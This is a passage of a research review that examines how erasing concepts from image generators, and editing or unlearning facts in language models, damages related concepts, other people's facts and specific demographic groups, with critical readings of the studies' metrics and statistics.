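| MACE | 12.3 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
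| CA | 0.3 | 5.9 | 13.0 |

Similar concepts did worse in all twelve comparisons. The difference was negligible only for objects under CA, because CA hardly erased them. About five in six pictures generated from prompts that named a target still showed it.

After MACE, UCE or ESD had erased "apple" from an image generator, a prompt for an orange tended to produce orange-coloured pictures without the features of the fruit. The generator still responded to "orange" as a colour but had lost much of the word's meaning as a fruit.

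How much random concepts lose depends on what counts as random. ESD lowered scores by 7 points for random objects but by 36 for random artists. A random object might be a bicycle when the target is a cat, but a random artist is still a painter. Most of the 40 artists in the test were also European, so much of the damage to "random" styles may be damage to moderately close neighbours. Styles also had a weaker baseline than objects.

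Brand logos were an exception to the pattern. Under MACE, the share of similar logos drawn correctly fell from 39.2 to 34.7 per cent, a slightly smaller loss than for random logos, which fell from 43.5 to 36.9. Wei and colleagues point to the small gap between the two under MACE, but the gap was wider in the unaltered model. ESD lowered both by about 12 points. The unaltered model drew logos less accurately than any other category, yet they lost much less than artistic styles under ESD and UCE. This is another exception to the idea that the concepts a model draws poorly lose the most.

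A fifth method, FMN, tries to erase a target by reducing the cross-attention the generator gives to its name. Wei and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1. It failed to erase objects but still damaged the model, lowering accuracy less for similar objects (from 92.8 to 80.3 per cent) than for random ones (from 92.9 to 75.0). This suggests that the extra losses for similar objects under ESD, UCE and MACE come from the erasure itself, rather than from similar objects being more fragile, although FMN's different base model makes the comparison less certain.

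All these results depend on the classifiers. In the supplement, Wei and colleagues compared the object classifier's labels with labels people assigned by hand. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for pictures from the unaltered generator but only 0.65 to 0.70 for pictures from three altered ones. Those pictures came from prompts for the erased objects, so the classifier may do better on retained objects. Some of the measured loss could still come from odd-looking pictures that a person would recognise but the classifier does not.

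### Did erasure improve the other celebrities?

Three of the methods seem to have made Stable Diffusion better at drawing other celebrities, which would be a strange result of making it forget one. Accuracy on random celebrities rose from 78.7 per cent to 89.9 per cent with MACE, 89.6 with CA and 86.6 with UCE.

Differences in how the altered models generated their pictures may partly explain the result. According to Wei and colleagues, CA uses more denoising steps, which roughly doubles the computation per picture, and UCE uses its own sampling procedure. Either difference could make faces clearer, regardless of how the erasure changed the weights. A fair comparison would run the unaltered weights with each method's own settings.

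This does not explain the gain under MACE, which uses the standard procedure. MACE might produce more pictures with large, front-facing faces, which the celebrity detector would identify more easily. Counting such faces before and after the erasure would test this.

*Set You Straight* tested the erasure of 100 celebrities with the same generator and celebrity detector but found no such improvement. Every altered model scored below the original model's 93.9 per cent on retained celebrities, with CA at 91.0 and MACE at 84.6. The gains Wei and colleagues measured therefore probably come from their set-up, unless such gains occur only when engineers erase one person at a time.

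The comparison between similar and random celebrities can still be valid despite this problem. If a change in sampling makes all faces easier to identify, it should help both sets by roughly the same amount, and the difference between them will still reflect the erasure. With UCE, random celebrities gained 8 points and similar ones lost 1, so a general improvement may have hidden damage of about 9 points to the similar celebrities.

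### The same name or the same face?

A celebrity can be similar to the erased one in an image generator because they share a name, look alike or have similar careers. The clearest examples involve shared first names, such as John Wayne and John Lennon in *Set You Straight*, and Bill Clinton and Bill Murray in Lu and colleagues' paper. In both papers, some methods damage images of the person who shares the first name, but a few chosen pictures cannot show how common this is.

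One reason to expect losses among similar concepts is that the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes text from left to right, so each word's embedding depends only on that word and those before it. The word "Paul" therefore has the same embedding in "a photo of Paul Walker" and "a photo of Paul Wesley". If an edit changes how the generator responds to that embedding, it changes the response for every Paul. The surnames have different embeddings, so an edit that acts mainly on those should do less harm.

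Lu and colleagues give timing as a second reason. Early in denoising, the picture is a vague outline that could become almost any face, and the person's identity becomes clear later. Changing the early steps in training can affect many people whose prompts share words, while changing mainly the later steps should affect only the path that leads to the target.

To test this, Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with and without a training schedule that concentrates on the later steps. The detector recognised 84.6 per cent of the retained celebrities with the schedule and 61.8 per cent without it. The schedule also made the erasure more thorough, cutting recognition of the erased celebrities from 18.7 to 4.3 per cent. Lu and colleagues say the schedule helps most when the targets have words in common and adds little otherwise. But the figures for retained celebrities are averages over all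 100, so they do not show how much of the gain went to people who share a name with a target.

The averages in *Set You Straight* have the same limitation, but they show how much the method matters. MACE and one variant of ESD each left about 4 per cent of the erased celebrities recognisable, but MACE preserved 85 per cent of the retained celebrities and the ESD variant only 39 per cent. Separate results for retained celebrities who do and do not share a name with a target would show whether names account for the difference.

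There is little evidence about people who look alike but do not share a name. Wei and colleagues erased the comedian Aziz Ansari, and ChatGPT's list of people similar to him included the actor Jackie Chan. After erasure with either UCE or ESD, the model drew Chan less well. A shared name cannot be the cause, since they have none, but the two men do not look much alike either. ChatGPT may have grouped them because both are famous for comedy or because both are of Asian descent.

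The extra loss for similar celebrities, up to 13 points, is therefore evidence about people who are similar according to a language model. It does not show whether the harm depends on similarity in face, career, ethnicity or something else. Tok's experiment with Arc2Face used no names, but its result is hard to interpret because the labels probably included duplicates.

Artists' styles provide better evidence that damage can spread without a shared name. "Claude Monet" and "Camille Pissarro" have no word in common, but when Wei and colleagues erased Monet's style, most of the methods they tested left the model unable to reproduce Pissarro's. This shows that closeness in meaning or appearance can be enough to spread the damage, at least for styles.

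It is less clear that the same would happen with faces, because many methods change only how the generator responds to text. Such an edit would affect a look-alike with a different name only if the text encoder placed the two names close together. CLIP learned its text embeddings by matching captions to pictures, so it may have done this for the names of people with similar faces. Methods such as ESD can also change the parts of the generator that draw the picture, which could damage its pictures of look-alikes even if their names are not close together.

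Researchers could separate the two causes by sorting retained celebrities into four sets, according to whether they share a name with the target and whether their faces score as similar to the target's on a face recogniser. The sets would need similar baselines. If celebrities who only look like the target lost more than those with neither connection, the face itself would matter. Researchers could start with the list of 200 celebrities that Lu and colleagues compiled, though few pairs on it may share a first name and also look alike.

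### What the gender and ethnicity scores measure

Wei and colleagues also tested whether erasure changes whom the generator draws by default. They wrote sets of matching prompts, such as "a person walking down a street", "a man walking down a street" and "a woman walking down a street". They then calculated

bias towards men = average of (similarity of the "person" picture to the "man" picture − its similarity to the "woman" picture)

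If the "person" picture has a similarity of 0.90 to the "man" picture and 0.88 to the "woman" picture, that set contributes 0.02 to the average. A positive average means that the generator's default person looks more like its men than its women. For ethnicity, the researchers used prompts for White, Black and Asian people, with the White pictures in place of the men's. They measured similarity with CLIP, which compares what pictures show, and with SSIM, which compares their visual structure.

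Wei and colleagues say in the main text that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but their figures support only part of this claim. The table shows the scores for the unaltered model and the range across the five kinds of target they erased with ESD (objects, celebrities, styles, unsafe content and logos).

| Measure | Compared group | Unaltered | After ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
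| CLIP | Women | 0.005 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
| CLIP | Black people | 0.031 | 0.024 to 0.028 |
| CLIP | Asian people | 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.021 |
| SSIM | Women | 0.051 | 0.046 to 0.052 |
| SSIM | Black people | 0.051 | 0.035 to 0.039 |
| SSIM | Asian people | 0.026 | 0.005 to 0.020 |

On the CLIP measure, gender bias rose for all five kinds of target, but neither ethnicity score rose above the original for any of them. The SSIM results in the supplement do not support the claim either. Both ethnicity scores fell for every kind of target, and the gender score rose only for artistic styles, by 0.001. CA is the method that shows a consistent rise on ethnicity. Its CLIP scores for Black and Asian people were higher than the original's for all five kinds of target, though often by only 0.001 or 0.002.

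Even the rise in gender bias under ESD is uncertain. The difference between one picture's two similarities has a standard deviation of about 0.09 in the twelve CLIP examples that the supplement shows. The unaltered model's score comes from 150 neutral pictures (15 prompts with ten pictures each), so with that much variation its standard error would be about 0.007, which is larger than the score of 0.005. The five increases are not independent confirmations because they all use this same baseline. If it happened to be too low, ESD would seem to increase bias every time.

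A bias score can fall because the model has lost an ability. Suppose an altered generator stopped responding to words for ethnicity. Given the same starting noise, it would draw the same picture for "a White person", "a Black person" and "a person". Its bias score would be zero, so it would appear fair even though it could no longer draw a Black person on request.

Something like this may have happened with FMN, the only method that consistently reduced bias. Its SSIM scores for ethnicity fell from more than 0.10 to 0.01 or less. Wei and colleagues suggest that its base model started out more biased and so had more room to improve. But FMN also heavily damaged retained objects, people and styles, and a generator that follows its prompts less closely would produce smaller differences between groups. Checking whether prompts for Black, Asian and White people still produce images of those people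 would separate the two explanations.

The bias scores also don't measure whether erasing one person harms others in the same group. Most of the erased targets were not people, so the scores mainly measure whether forgetting a clock or a cat changes the default person. For celebrities, Wei and colleagues average the scores over ten targets they chose to balance gender and ethnicity. If erasing a woman moved the default towards men and erasing a man moved it towards women, the effects would cancel out in the average.

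The celebrity test could show whether particular groups suffer, but Wei and colleagues do not split their results by group. They considered gender and ethnicity when choosing their 50 celebrities and charted the mix, but for each method they report only one average for random celebrities and one for similar celebrities. *Set You Straight* and Lu and colleagues report only overall averages for their 100 retained celebrities.

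Shared names could also skew a comparison between groups. Erasing several men called John would mostly put the generator's images of other men at risk, because few women have that name. The generator could then lose more men than women even if it stored men's faces no closer together than women's. Where many people share a few surnames, an erasure might likewise affect more people than it would elsewhere.

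## Whose facts change when a language model's record of one person is edited?

Changing one fact about a person can lower a language model's confidence in the same kind of fact about other people. The main study of which people are affected found that confidence fell most for East Asians and Africans, but only when one editing method was used to change citizenship. Several other edits lowered confidence more for Europeans and North Americans. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer editing methods.

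### How researchers check that other facts stay the same

Knowledge editing gives a model a new answer, and some related facts should change to match it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) points out that if an edit moves Lionel Messi to another team, the league he plays in may change too. Locality, also called specificity, means that an edit leaves everything else unchanged.

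Many locality tests use CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each statement comes with ten "neighbourhood prompts" about other subjects who share the edited subject's original answer. In an example from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), the edit changes the singer Selma Kurz's workplace from Vienna to London, and one prompt is about where Leibniz worked. The model passes if it still gives Vienna a higher probability than London, and the locality score is the share of prompts it passes.

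This test is easy to pass. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made it harder by putting the edited statement in front of each prompt. On the original test, ROME lowered GPT-J's score from 0.83 to 0.79. On the harder version, it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.33. The 99 per cent confidence intervals were about 0.01 wide, so chance cannot explain this drop.

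Another common test, ZsRE, compares the model's answers with a fixed answer key, even where the model answered differently before any edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that only about 33 per cent of the key matched Llama 3's original answers. They then compared ten editing methods by checking whether the model's most likely next token after each question stayed the same. After edits with RLEdit, it stayed the same for fewer than 2 per cent of the questions, but the usual score, which counts correct tokens in the answer, fell only from 38.6 to 36.7 per cent.

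If researchers report only an average, readers can't tell who is affected, even when the test is sensitive. Suppose 950 of 1,000 questions are about Europeans and 50 are about Africans. If an edit makes the model wrong on 20 more of the questions about Africans and does not change its other answers, accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points overall but by 40 points on the questions about Africans.

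### A test that separates people by group

In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) built SeeSaw-CF, a dataset of 3,516 cases covering five properties: field of work, native language, citizenship, birthplace and gender. Some cases test whether editing a property of one person changes the same property for other people, and the rest test whether it changes the edited person's other properties. Together, the cases include hundreds of thousands of sentences for the model to complete.

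The researchers compared three editing methods:

- Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact but limits how far each weight can move.
- MEND uses small trained networks to convert the training gradient into a change of weights.
- MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers.

The preprint tested these methods on GPT-J and gives detailed results by group. The published version covers five language models.

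CounterFact tests models on people who share the old answer, but Halevy and colleagues tested them on people who share the new one. In one example, they changed the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English, then asked the model for the native language of Barack Obama, a native English speaker. They reasoned that a real change to an old answer might also apply to others who share it, whereas an edit gives no reason to change the answer for people for whom the new one was already true.

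For each person tested, the margin is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the edited person's old answer. The score is

margin after the edit − margin before the edit

A negative score means that the model has become less confident in the right answer. The probabilities below are invented.

| | "English" for Obama | "Dutch" for Obama | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
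| Before the edit | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | |
| After a disruptive edit | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| After an edit that spreads | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | +0.34 |

The last row shows a weakness in the test. An edit that makes the model favor English for everyone scores well, because English is the right answer for everyone tested. The same edit might make the model call Rembrandt a native English speaker, but the test includes no Dutch speakers. Under ROME's formula, similar subjects usually receive part of the same correction, so this test would often record that kind of collateral damage as an improvement.

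This may have happened with gender. After MEND's gender edits, average scores for the racial groups ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. The margin cannot exceed 1, so GPT-J must have gone from almost no preference between the two answers to near certainty. It may have learned to complete "[name]'s gender is" with a gender instead of some other word, or it may have started giving the new gender for everyone. Testing people of the old gender as well would show which of these happened.

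### Which groups lost confidence?

The table gives GPT-J's average scores by region for the three properties with the clearest losses. An asterisk marks a score significantly below zero at the 5 per cent level, and a dash means there were no people to test.

| Edit and method | North America | Western Europe | Eastern Europe | Middle East | Africa | East Asia | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
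| Language, fine-tuning | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* | −0.01* | 0.00 | −0.07* |
| Language, MEND | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language, MEMIT | −0.04* | −0.08* | −0.06* | −0.07* | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Citizenship, fine-tuning | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02* | −0.02* | 0.01 | −0.09* | – |
| Citizenship, MEND | −0.02* | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.20* | −0.28* | – |
| Citizenship, MEMIT | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | – |
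| Birthplace, fine-tuning | −0.11* | −0.13* | −0.08* | – | −0.05 | −0.05 | – |
| Birthplace, MEND | −0.15* | −0.14* | −0.10* | – | −0.09 | −0.06 | – |
| Birthplace, MEMIT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 | – | 0.04 | 0.13 | – |

Halevy and colleagues say in the published abstract that edited models become less confident about Asian and African subjects. The GPT-J figures support this mainly for citizenship edits made with MEND. Scores for Africans fell in four of the nine tests, but they fell further than scores for Western Europeans in only one. Birthplace edits made with fine-tuning and with MEND most harmed knowledge about North Americans and Western Europeans. Language edits made with MEMIT reduced confidence about both of those groups but not about Africans or Asians.

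Results by race are mixed in the same way:

| Edit and method | White | Jewish | Latine | Black | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship, fine-tuning | −0.02* | −0.01* | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.03* |
| Citizenship, MEND | −0.03* | 0.03 | −0.09 | −0.10* | −0.22* |
| Birthplace, fine-tuning | −0.12* | −0.12* | −0.07* | −0.10* | −0.03 |
| Birthplace, MEND | −0.15* | −0.16* | −0.08* | −0.13* | −0.01 |

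The model's confidence in facts about East Asians fell the most when MEND changed citizenship and the least when it changed birthplace. Edits to people's field of work barely affected any group, with scores between −0.02 and 0.05.

Men and women fared almost equally. Their average scores differed by at most 0.013 on each of the four properties compared, and men sometimes had the larger loss. After MEND's citizenship edits, for example, the score was −0.096 for men and −0.083 for women.

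### Why citizenship stands out

Halevy and colleagues also split MEND's citizenship results by the continent of the new country. After edits towards African and Asian countries, GPT-J became less confident about actual citizens of those countries. For North Americans, it stayed about as confident as before, whatever their race. This suggests that the loss of confidence has more to do with the country than with a person's race.

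However, the design makes it hard to separate the effect of a group from the effect of the edits used to test it. Everyone tested after an edit must share the new answer, so Japanese citizens are tested only after the model's record of someone else is changed to Japanese, and American citizens only after someone else's is changed to American. The difference between the two groups could therefore come from how MEND inserts the words "Japan" and "United States", and not from how the model represents the people.

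The list of 90 possible citizenships was also mostly European, with 77 entries from Europe, six from Asia, two from Africa and two from North America. Each edit changed a person's citizenship to a country on another continent. Most of these people were white men, many of them European, so the new country often came from the 13 entries outside Europe. Much of the African result could come from just two countries. If one had a score of −0.40 and the other a score of zero, the average would be the reported −0.20, even though only one country's citizens had been affected.

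Results for each country would settle this. Researchers could also settle it by making one edit, such as changing a person's citizenship from German to Kenyan, and then asking the model about the citizenship of Kenyans, Germans, Japanese and Americans.

### Rarity, missing tags and small groups

The GPT-J results give little support to the idea that facts about Asians and Africans might be easier to dislodge because language models are usually trained on less text about them than about Europeans and North Americans. MEND's citizenship edits lowered the average margin for East Asians by 0.28. For the margin to fall that far, GPT-J must have started out fairly confident about these people, unless the edits made the old country more likely, which is the opposite of their purpose.

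Newer evidence also counts against a simple rarity explanation. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) linked 432,562 facts into a network in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They trained four recent models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false statements, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then retested each model on facts one to five links away that it had previously got right.

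In all four models, a fact was more likely to become wrong if many other facts had the same answer. By this measure, facts about American citizenship should be more likely to become wrong than facts about Kenyan citizenship, but MEND had the opposite effect on GPT-J. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues tested only facts that the models already knew and used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices.

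In the same experiment, closer facts were more likely to become wrong. The share in Qwen3.5-9B was 94 per cent for facts one link away and 75 per cent for those five links away. Similar names also raised the error rate, but only when they were nearly identical. The rate was 64 per cent for those pairs and about 35 per cent for pairs with little resemblance. Nearly identical names made up less than 1 per cent of the pairs, so they explain few of the errors.

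These error rates are so high that much of the damage may be general. In another of their tests, after 100 updates from CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B gave wrong answers on 90 per cent of the facts it had previously answered correctly, none of which shared an entity with the updates.

Missing data may also distort the comparison between groups. Halevy and colleagues used each person's ethnic group in Wikidata, a public database, to assign a race and a region. The comparisons by race and region therefore leave out anyone without a usable ethnic tag, but the averages for men and women don't require a tag. After MEND's birthplace edits, the score was about −0.06 for both men and women. Every region in the table lost at least that much, and most lost far more. People without a tag therefore probably lost less, and the tagged people may not represent their groups.

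The preprint gives no confidence intervals or group sizes, but the sizes may have been uneven. Under MEND's citizenship edits, a loss of 0.03 among white people was significant, while a loss of 0.09 among Latine people was not. The asterisks mark only whether a group's score was significantly below zero, and a claim of unequal harm requires showing that one group lost more than another.

Even the asterisks may overstate the evidence, because the test sentences are not independent. One edit can produce hundreds of them, and an odd result for that edit will affect them all. A more cautious analysis would treat each edit or each country as one observation. With only two African countries, the uncertainty would be large.

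The test's wording could also affect the results, because it used only one sentence for citizenship ("[name] is a citizen of") and one for birthplace. If an edit made the model less likely to complete the citizenship sentence with a particular country's name, the score would fall for all of that country's citizens, even if the model would still give the right country when asked another way. Testing each fact with several wordings would help rule this out.

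None of these explanations is sufficient alone, because all three methods were tested on the same kinds of people and questions. MEND lowered the citizenship scores of Africans and East Asians, but MEMIT raised them by 0.11 and 0.09. Those groups' vulnerability must therefore depend on how MEND changes the weights. MEMIT's gains may not be improvements, since they could mean that it shifted the model's answers for everyone towards the new country.

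### Other facts about the edited person

An edit can also damage the rest of the edited person's record. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-J ranked the correct answer above all the alternatives.

| Property edited | Property checked | Unaltered | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Field of work | 23.7 | 16.5 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Birthplace | Field of work | 21.8 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 12.3 |
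| Citizenship | Field of work | 18.1 | 19.6 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 27.9 | 26.8 | 11.2 | 20.1 |

Changing people's gender with MEND removed nearly all of GPT-J's knowledge of which fields they worked in. Halevy and colleagues report that edits to birthplace, citizenship or gender were particularly harmful to knowledge of unrelated properties in several of the five models. This result is more secure than the comparison between regions because it compares the same people before and after the edit.

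Editing one fact about a person can reasonably change others. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) notes that if an edit makes the German chemist Carl Bosch Canadian, the model might reasonably change his birthplace to Canada too. The edit should not change his gender. Similarly, a physicist's field does not depend on gender, so the losses in the first row are clearly collateral damage.

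The edits also affected longer texts. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of passages that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They scored each flaw 1 if it was more present afterwards, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 if there was no difference. Sexism scores averaged 0.51 for gender edits, and xenophobia scores averaged 0.17 for citizenship edits. A passage about the physicist Arthur Schawlow began by describing him as "a female cat".

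Most of the gender edits changed a man's recorded gender to female, and most of the citizenship edits replaced a European citizenship with one from Asia, the Middle East or Africa. There were too few edits in the opposite direction to tell from the scores how much of the harm comes from prejudice about the new group and how much from contradicting the model's existing information. An edited model's description of a man as a cat suggests that the edit disrupted the model, but Halevy and colleagues also warn that such gender edits could produce dehumanising text about transgender women, whose records may need this change.

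### Newer editors and newer models

Later research has focused on making many edits in succession. Methods that ignore earlier edits typically degrade after a few hundred, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), while methods that account for them can last for thousands. The paper's own method kept working on Qwen3-8B after tens of thousands. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that older editors produced garbled text or lost their edits, especially the earliest ones, in a test that ran to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests up to 2 million edits.

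These advances make the demographic question more pressing, since an operator can now change thousands of people's records without the model obviously collapsing. If each edit slightly weakens facts about the same group, the losses could add up. Standard locality scores would not show this. *HoReN* (2026), for example, pairs each edit with one unrelated question and averages the results.

It is also unclear whether larger models are safer to edit. Li et al. (2024) found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that larger models and those trained to follow instructions withstood editing better, which would make GPT-J a poor guide to current systems. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, errors persisted further from the edited fact in the larger models, and the smallest model was the most resistant.

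No one appears to have replicated the demographic result. The nearest later work uses editing to reduce prejudice. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks to make models equally likely to produce stereotyped sentences and their opposites. Llama 3 8B preferred the gender stereotype in 72 per cent of cases before editing and 49 per cent afterwards, close to the ideal of 50. Its score for preferring meaningful sentences to nonsensical ones fell by 13 points. The experiment measures general stereotypes, so it cannot show whether changing one person's record weakens what a model knows about other people in a particular group.

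## What else does a language model lose when it is made to forget a person or subject?

A language model that has been made to forget a subject often fails at harmless questions close to it, even when its scores on general tests barely change. It also does worse on questions about people connected with a forgotten person. The cause is less certain, because a model can also fail these questions if it refuses too often or if its knowledge as a whole has been damaged.

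### Forgetting everything about someone

Making a model forget a person means removing every fact about them, however a user phrases the question, whereas an edit replaces one answer. In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) needed 15,651 question-and-answer pairs to cover what Wikipedia reports about 20 famous people, or nearly 800 per person.

Many of those facts are also about somebody else. One question about the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo concerns his mother's occupation. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about who starred with Jackie Chan in a series of films. A model that forgets the answer also loses a fact about the actors Sammo Hung and Yuen Biao, so the task itself involves losing some facts about connected people.

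Most methods make the forgotten answers less likely while continuing ordinary training on a retain set. Let r be the probability of a forgotten answer divided by its probability in the unaltered model. Gradient ascent minimises log r, which has no lower limit, so it pushes just as hard however unlikely the answer becomes. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises

log(1 + r^η)

which cannot fall below zero, so its push weakens as r shrinks. Choi and colleagues set η to 0.1. At that setting, the push on log r is still 77 per cent of its initial strength when the answer is 100 times less likely, and 18 per cent when it is ten billion times less likely. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", or disrupt its internal activations whenever it reads the forgotten text.

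The retain set greatly reduces the loss of general ability. When Choi and colleagues used gradient ascent alone on Llama 3.1 8B, its average score on eight general benchmarks fell from 64.7 to 33.8 per cent. NPO alone lowered it to 37.5. With a retain set, the score was 61.5 for gradient ascent and 62.8 for NPO.

### Harmless questions about a forgotten subject

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless questions that a model could answer before it forgot something but not afterwards. They took 50 harmful texts on topics such as drugs and weapons, picked four keywords from each, and had a language model write a harmless question about each keyword. For instance, a text about mixing two substances to make a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They did the same with five keywords from each of 200 biology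 texts. They then removed invalid questions and any answerable from the forgotten texts, which left 161 questions from the harmful texts and 105 from the biology texts.

The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral for the harmful texts and Zephyr for biology. LLMU and GAKL use gradient ascent with a retain set, and LLMU also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to the forgotten prompts. NPOGD combines NPO with a retain set. RMU, the method used for biology, disrupts the model's activations. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

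The table compares these "adjacent" questions with two standard benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and MT-Bench is a test with graded written answers.

| Method | Adjacent questions: average grade | Adjacent questions: lowest grade afterwards | MT-Bench: average grade | MMLU: % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 6.7 → 5.1 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.7 → 5.5 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
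| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.7 → 6.0 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.3 → 7.0 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

None of the unaltered models' answers to the adjacent questions received the lowest grade, which usually means that an answer is incomplete or gibberish.

MMLU scores did not reveal the damage, partly because a model only has to choose an option, which it may still manage when it can no longer write a coherent answer. Most MMLU questions also have little to do with the forgotten texts. LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD used a third benchmark, TruthfulQA, as their retain set, and scores on it rose.

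MT-Bench grades also fell somewhat, especially under LLMU, so part of the loss on adjacent questions probably comes from worse writing in general. But the average grade on adjacent questions fell at least twice as far as the MT-Bench grade under every method, and about 11 times as far under RMU, so closeness to the forgotten material seems to matter too.

Ko and colleagues also trained a model to write questions that the altered models would fail. Up to 98.7 per cent of the answers received the lowest grade. That figure measures how well the search worked, not how much harmless knowledge the models lost, because the researchers kept only questions that had already produced gibberish. Still, the failures could be quite broad. After RMU, for example, Zephyr could not explain coherently how virology relates to other sciences.

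Repairing the holes was difficult. Further training on the failed questions raised LLMU's average grade on adjacent questions above 7 again, but it also brought back harmful answers to 10 per cent of the forgotten prompts under one training objective and 90 per cent under another. Ko and colleagues then added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the erasure from the start. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent answers with the lowest grade fell from 38.5 per cent to 8.1, rose to 65.2, then fell to 27.6.

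### Models that also take pictures

In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the test to models that answer questions about pictures. They made two such models forget 6,128 unsafe question-and-answer pairs, each with a picture. To write the test prompts, they took patterns from the unsafe answers, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B", and applied them to everyday topics like cooking and gardening.

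The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that still succeeded and the average quality of answers to the harmless prompts, graded from 1 to 10.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B: harmful requests | LLaVA-1.5-7B: harmless answers | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: harmful requests | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65.0% | 7.17 | 17.0% | 7.19 |
| KL-Min | 60.3% | 2.85 | 24.8% | 7.13 |
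| NPO | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.0% | 1.02 |
| PO | 5.4% | 3.96 | 5.6% | 2.67 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 1.47 | 0.0% | 1.19 |

You et al. conclude that standard methods forget the unsafe material and largely preserve general ability, but leave severe gaps. Only PO, a form of preference training, and RMU fit that description. NPO ruined both models, which scored zero on all three general benchmarks, so the damage was obvious. KL-Min, which tries to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original ones, barely reduced harmful answers in LLaVA but still lowered the quality of harmless ones. In Qwen, it neither reduced harmful answers nor lowered the quality of harmless ones.

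The clearest example of hidden damage comes from RMU, which raised LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, from 23.8 to 25.3 while the quality of its harmless answers collapsed. Some of the damage showed on another benchmark, VizWiz, where LLaVA's score fell from 39.6 to 31.7. PO made LLaVA refuse 32.5 per cent of the harmless prompts, up from 1.25 per cent.

You and colleagues developed a method, SPAR, which shields common language patterns from the erasure. In LLaVA, it blocked all the harmful requests and kept answer quality at 7.07. In Qwen, it also preserved quality, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 17 to 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that SPAR wrongly treated Qwen's refusals as a general pattern to protect.

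These results cannot show whether making a model forget a person in one picture affects its answers about people in similar pictures, because the forgotten material was unsafe advice and the harmless prompts were about everyday tasks. Testing that would require asking the same questions about photographs of the target, of look-alikes and of unrelated people.

### Shared wording and shared meaning

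*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) shows how superficial overlap between texts can spread the damage from unlearning. For example, a question about mixing cake batter shares a word with bomb-making instructions but little of their meaning. Sondej and Yang calculated the weight change that would make a model forget that the capital of France is Paris, and measured its cosine similarity to the changes that would make it forget other statements. As with gradients, a higher similarity should mean more disturbance to the other statement.

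For "The capital of Spain is Madrid", the similarity was 84 per cent. "Paris" could become a less likely ending because the model loses the fact about France, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". Either of the last two losses would affect Spain too.

The word "is" cannot fully explain the similarity, because "The library is quiet" scored −1 per cent. Facts about what salt and diamonds contain scored about 10 per cent. The Spain example shares both the sentence pattern and the subject of capital cities, so it does not show whether the similarity comes from wording or meaning.

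Sondej and Yang conclude that forgetting spreads substantially to other languages only where the words are similar. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, the same fact about Paris scored 54 per cent when translated into German, 48 in Spanish, 16 in Russian and 4 in Portuguese. They point to German "ist" and Spanish "es", which resemble "is".

Portuguese fits that explanation poorly. "A capital de França é Paris" is nearly the same as the Spanish sentence and spells "Paris" as English does, yet it had the lowest score. The last word before the answer may matter most, since the model predicts the answer from that position. Portuguese has "é" there, and the Russian sentence has no verb. This is only a guess, because each language had only one sentence. The percentages compare weight changes, so they do not show how often a model would get the translated question wrong.

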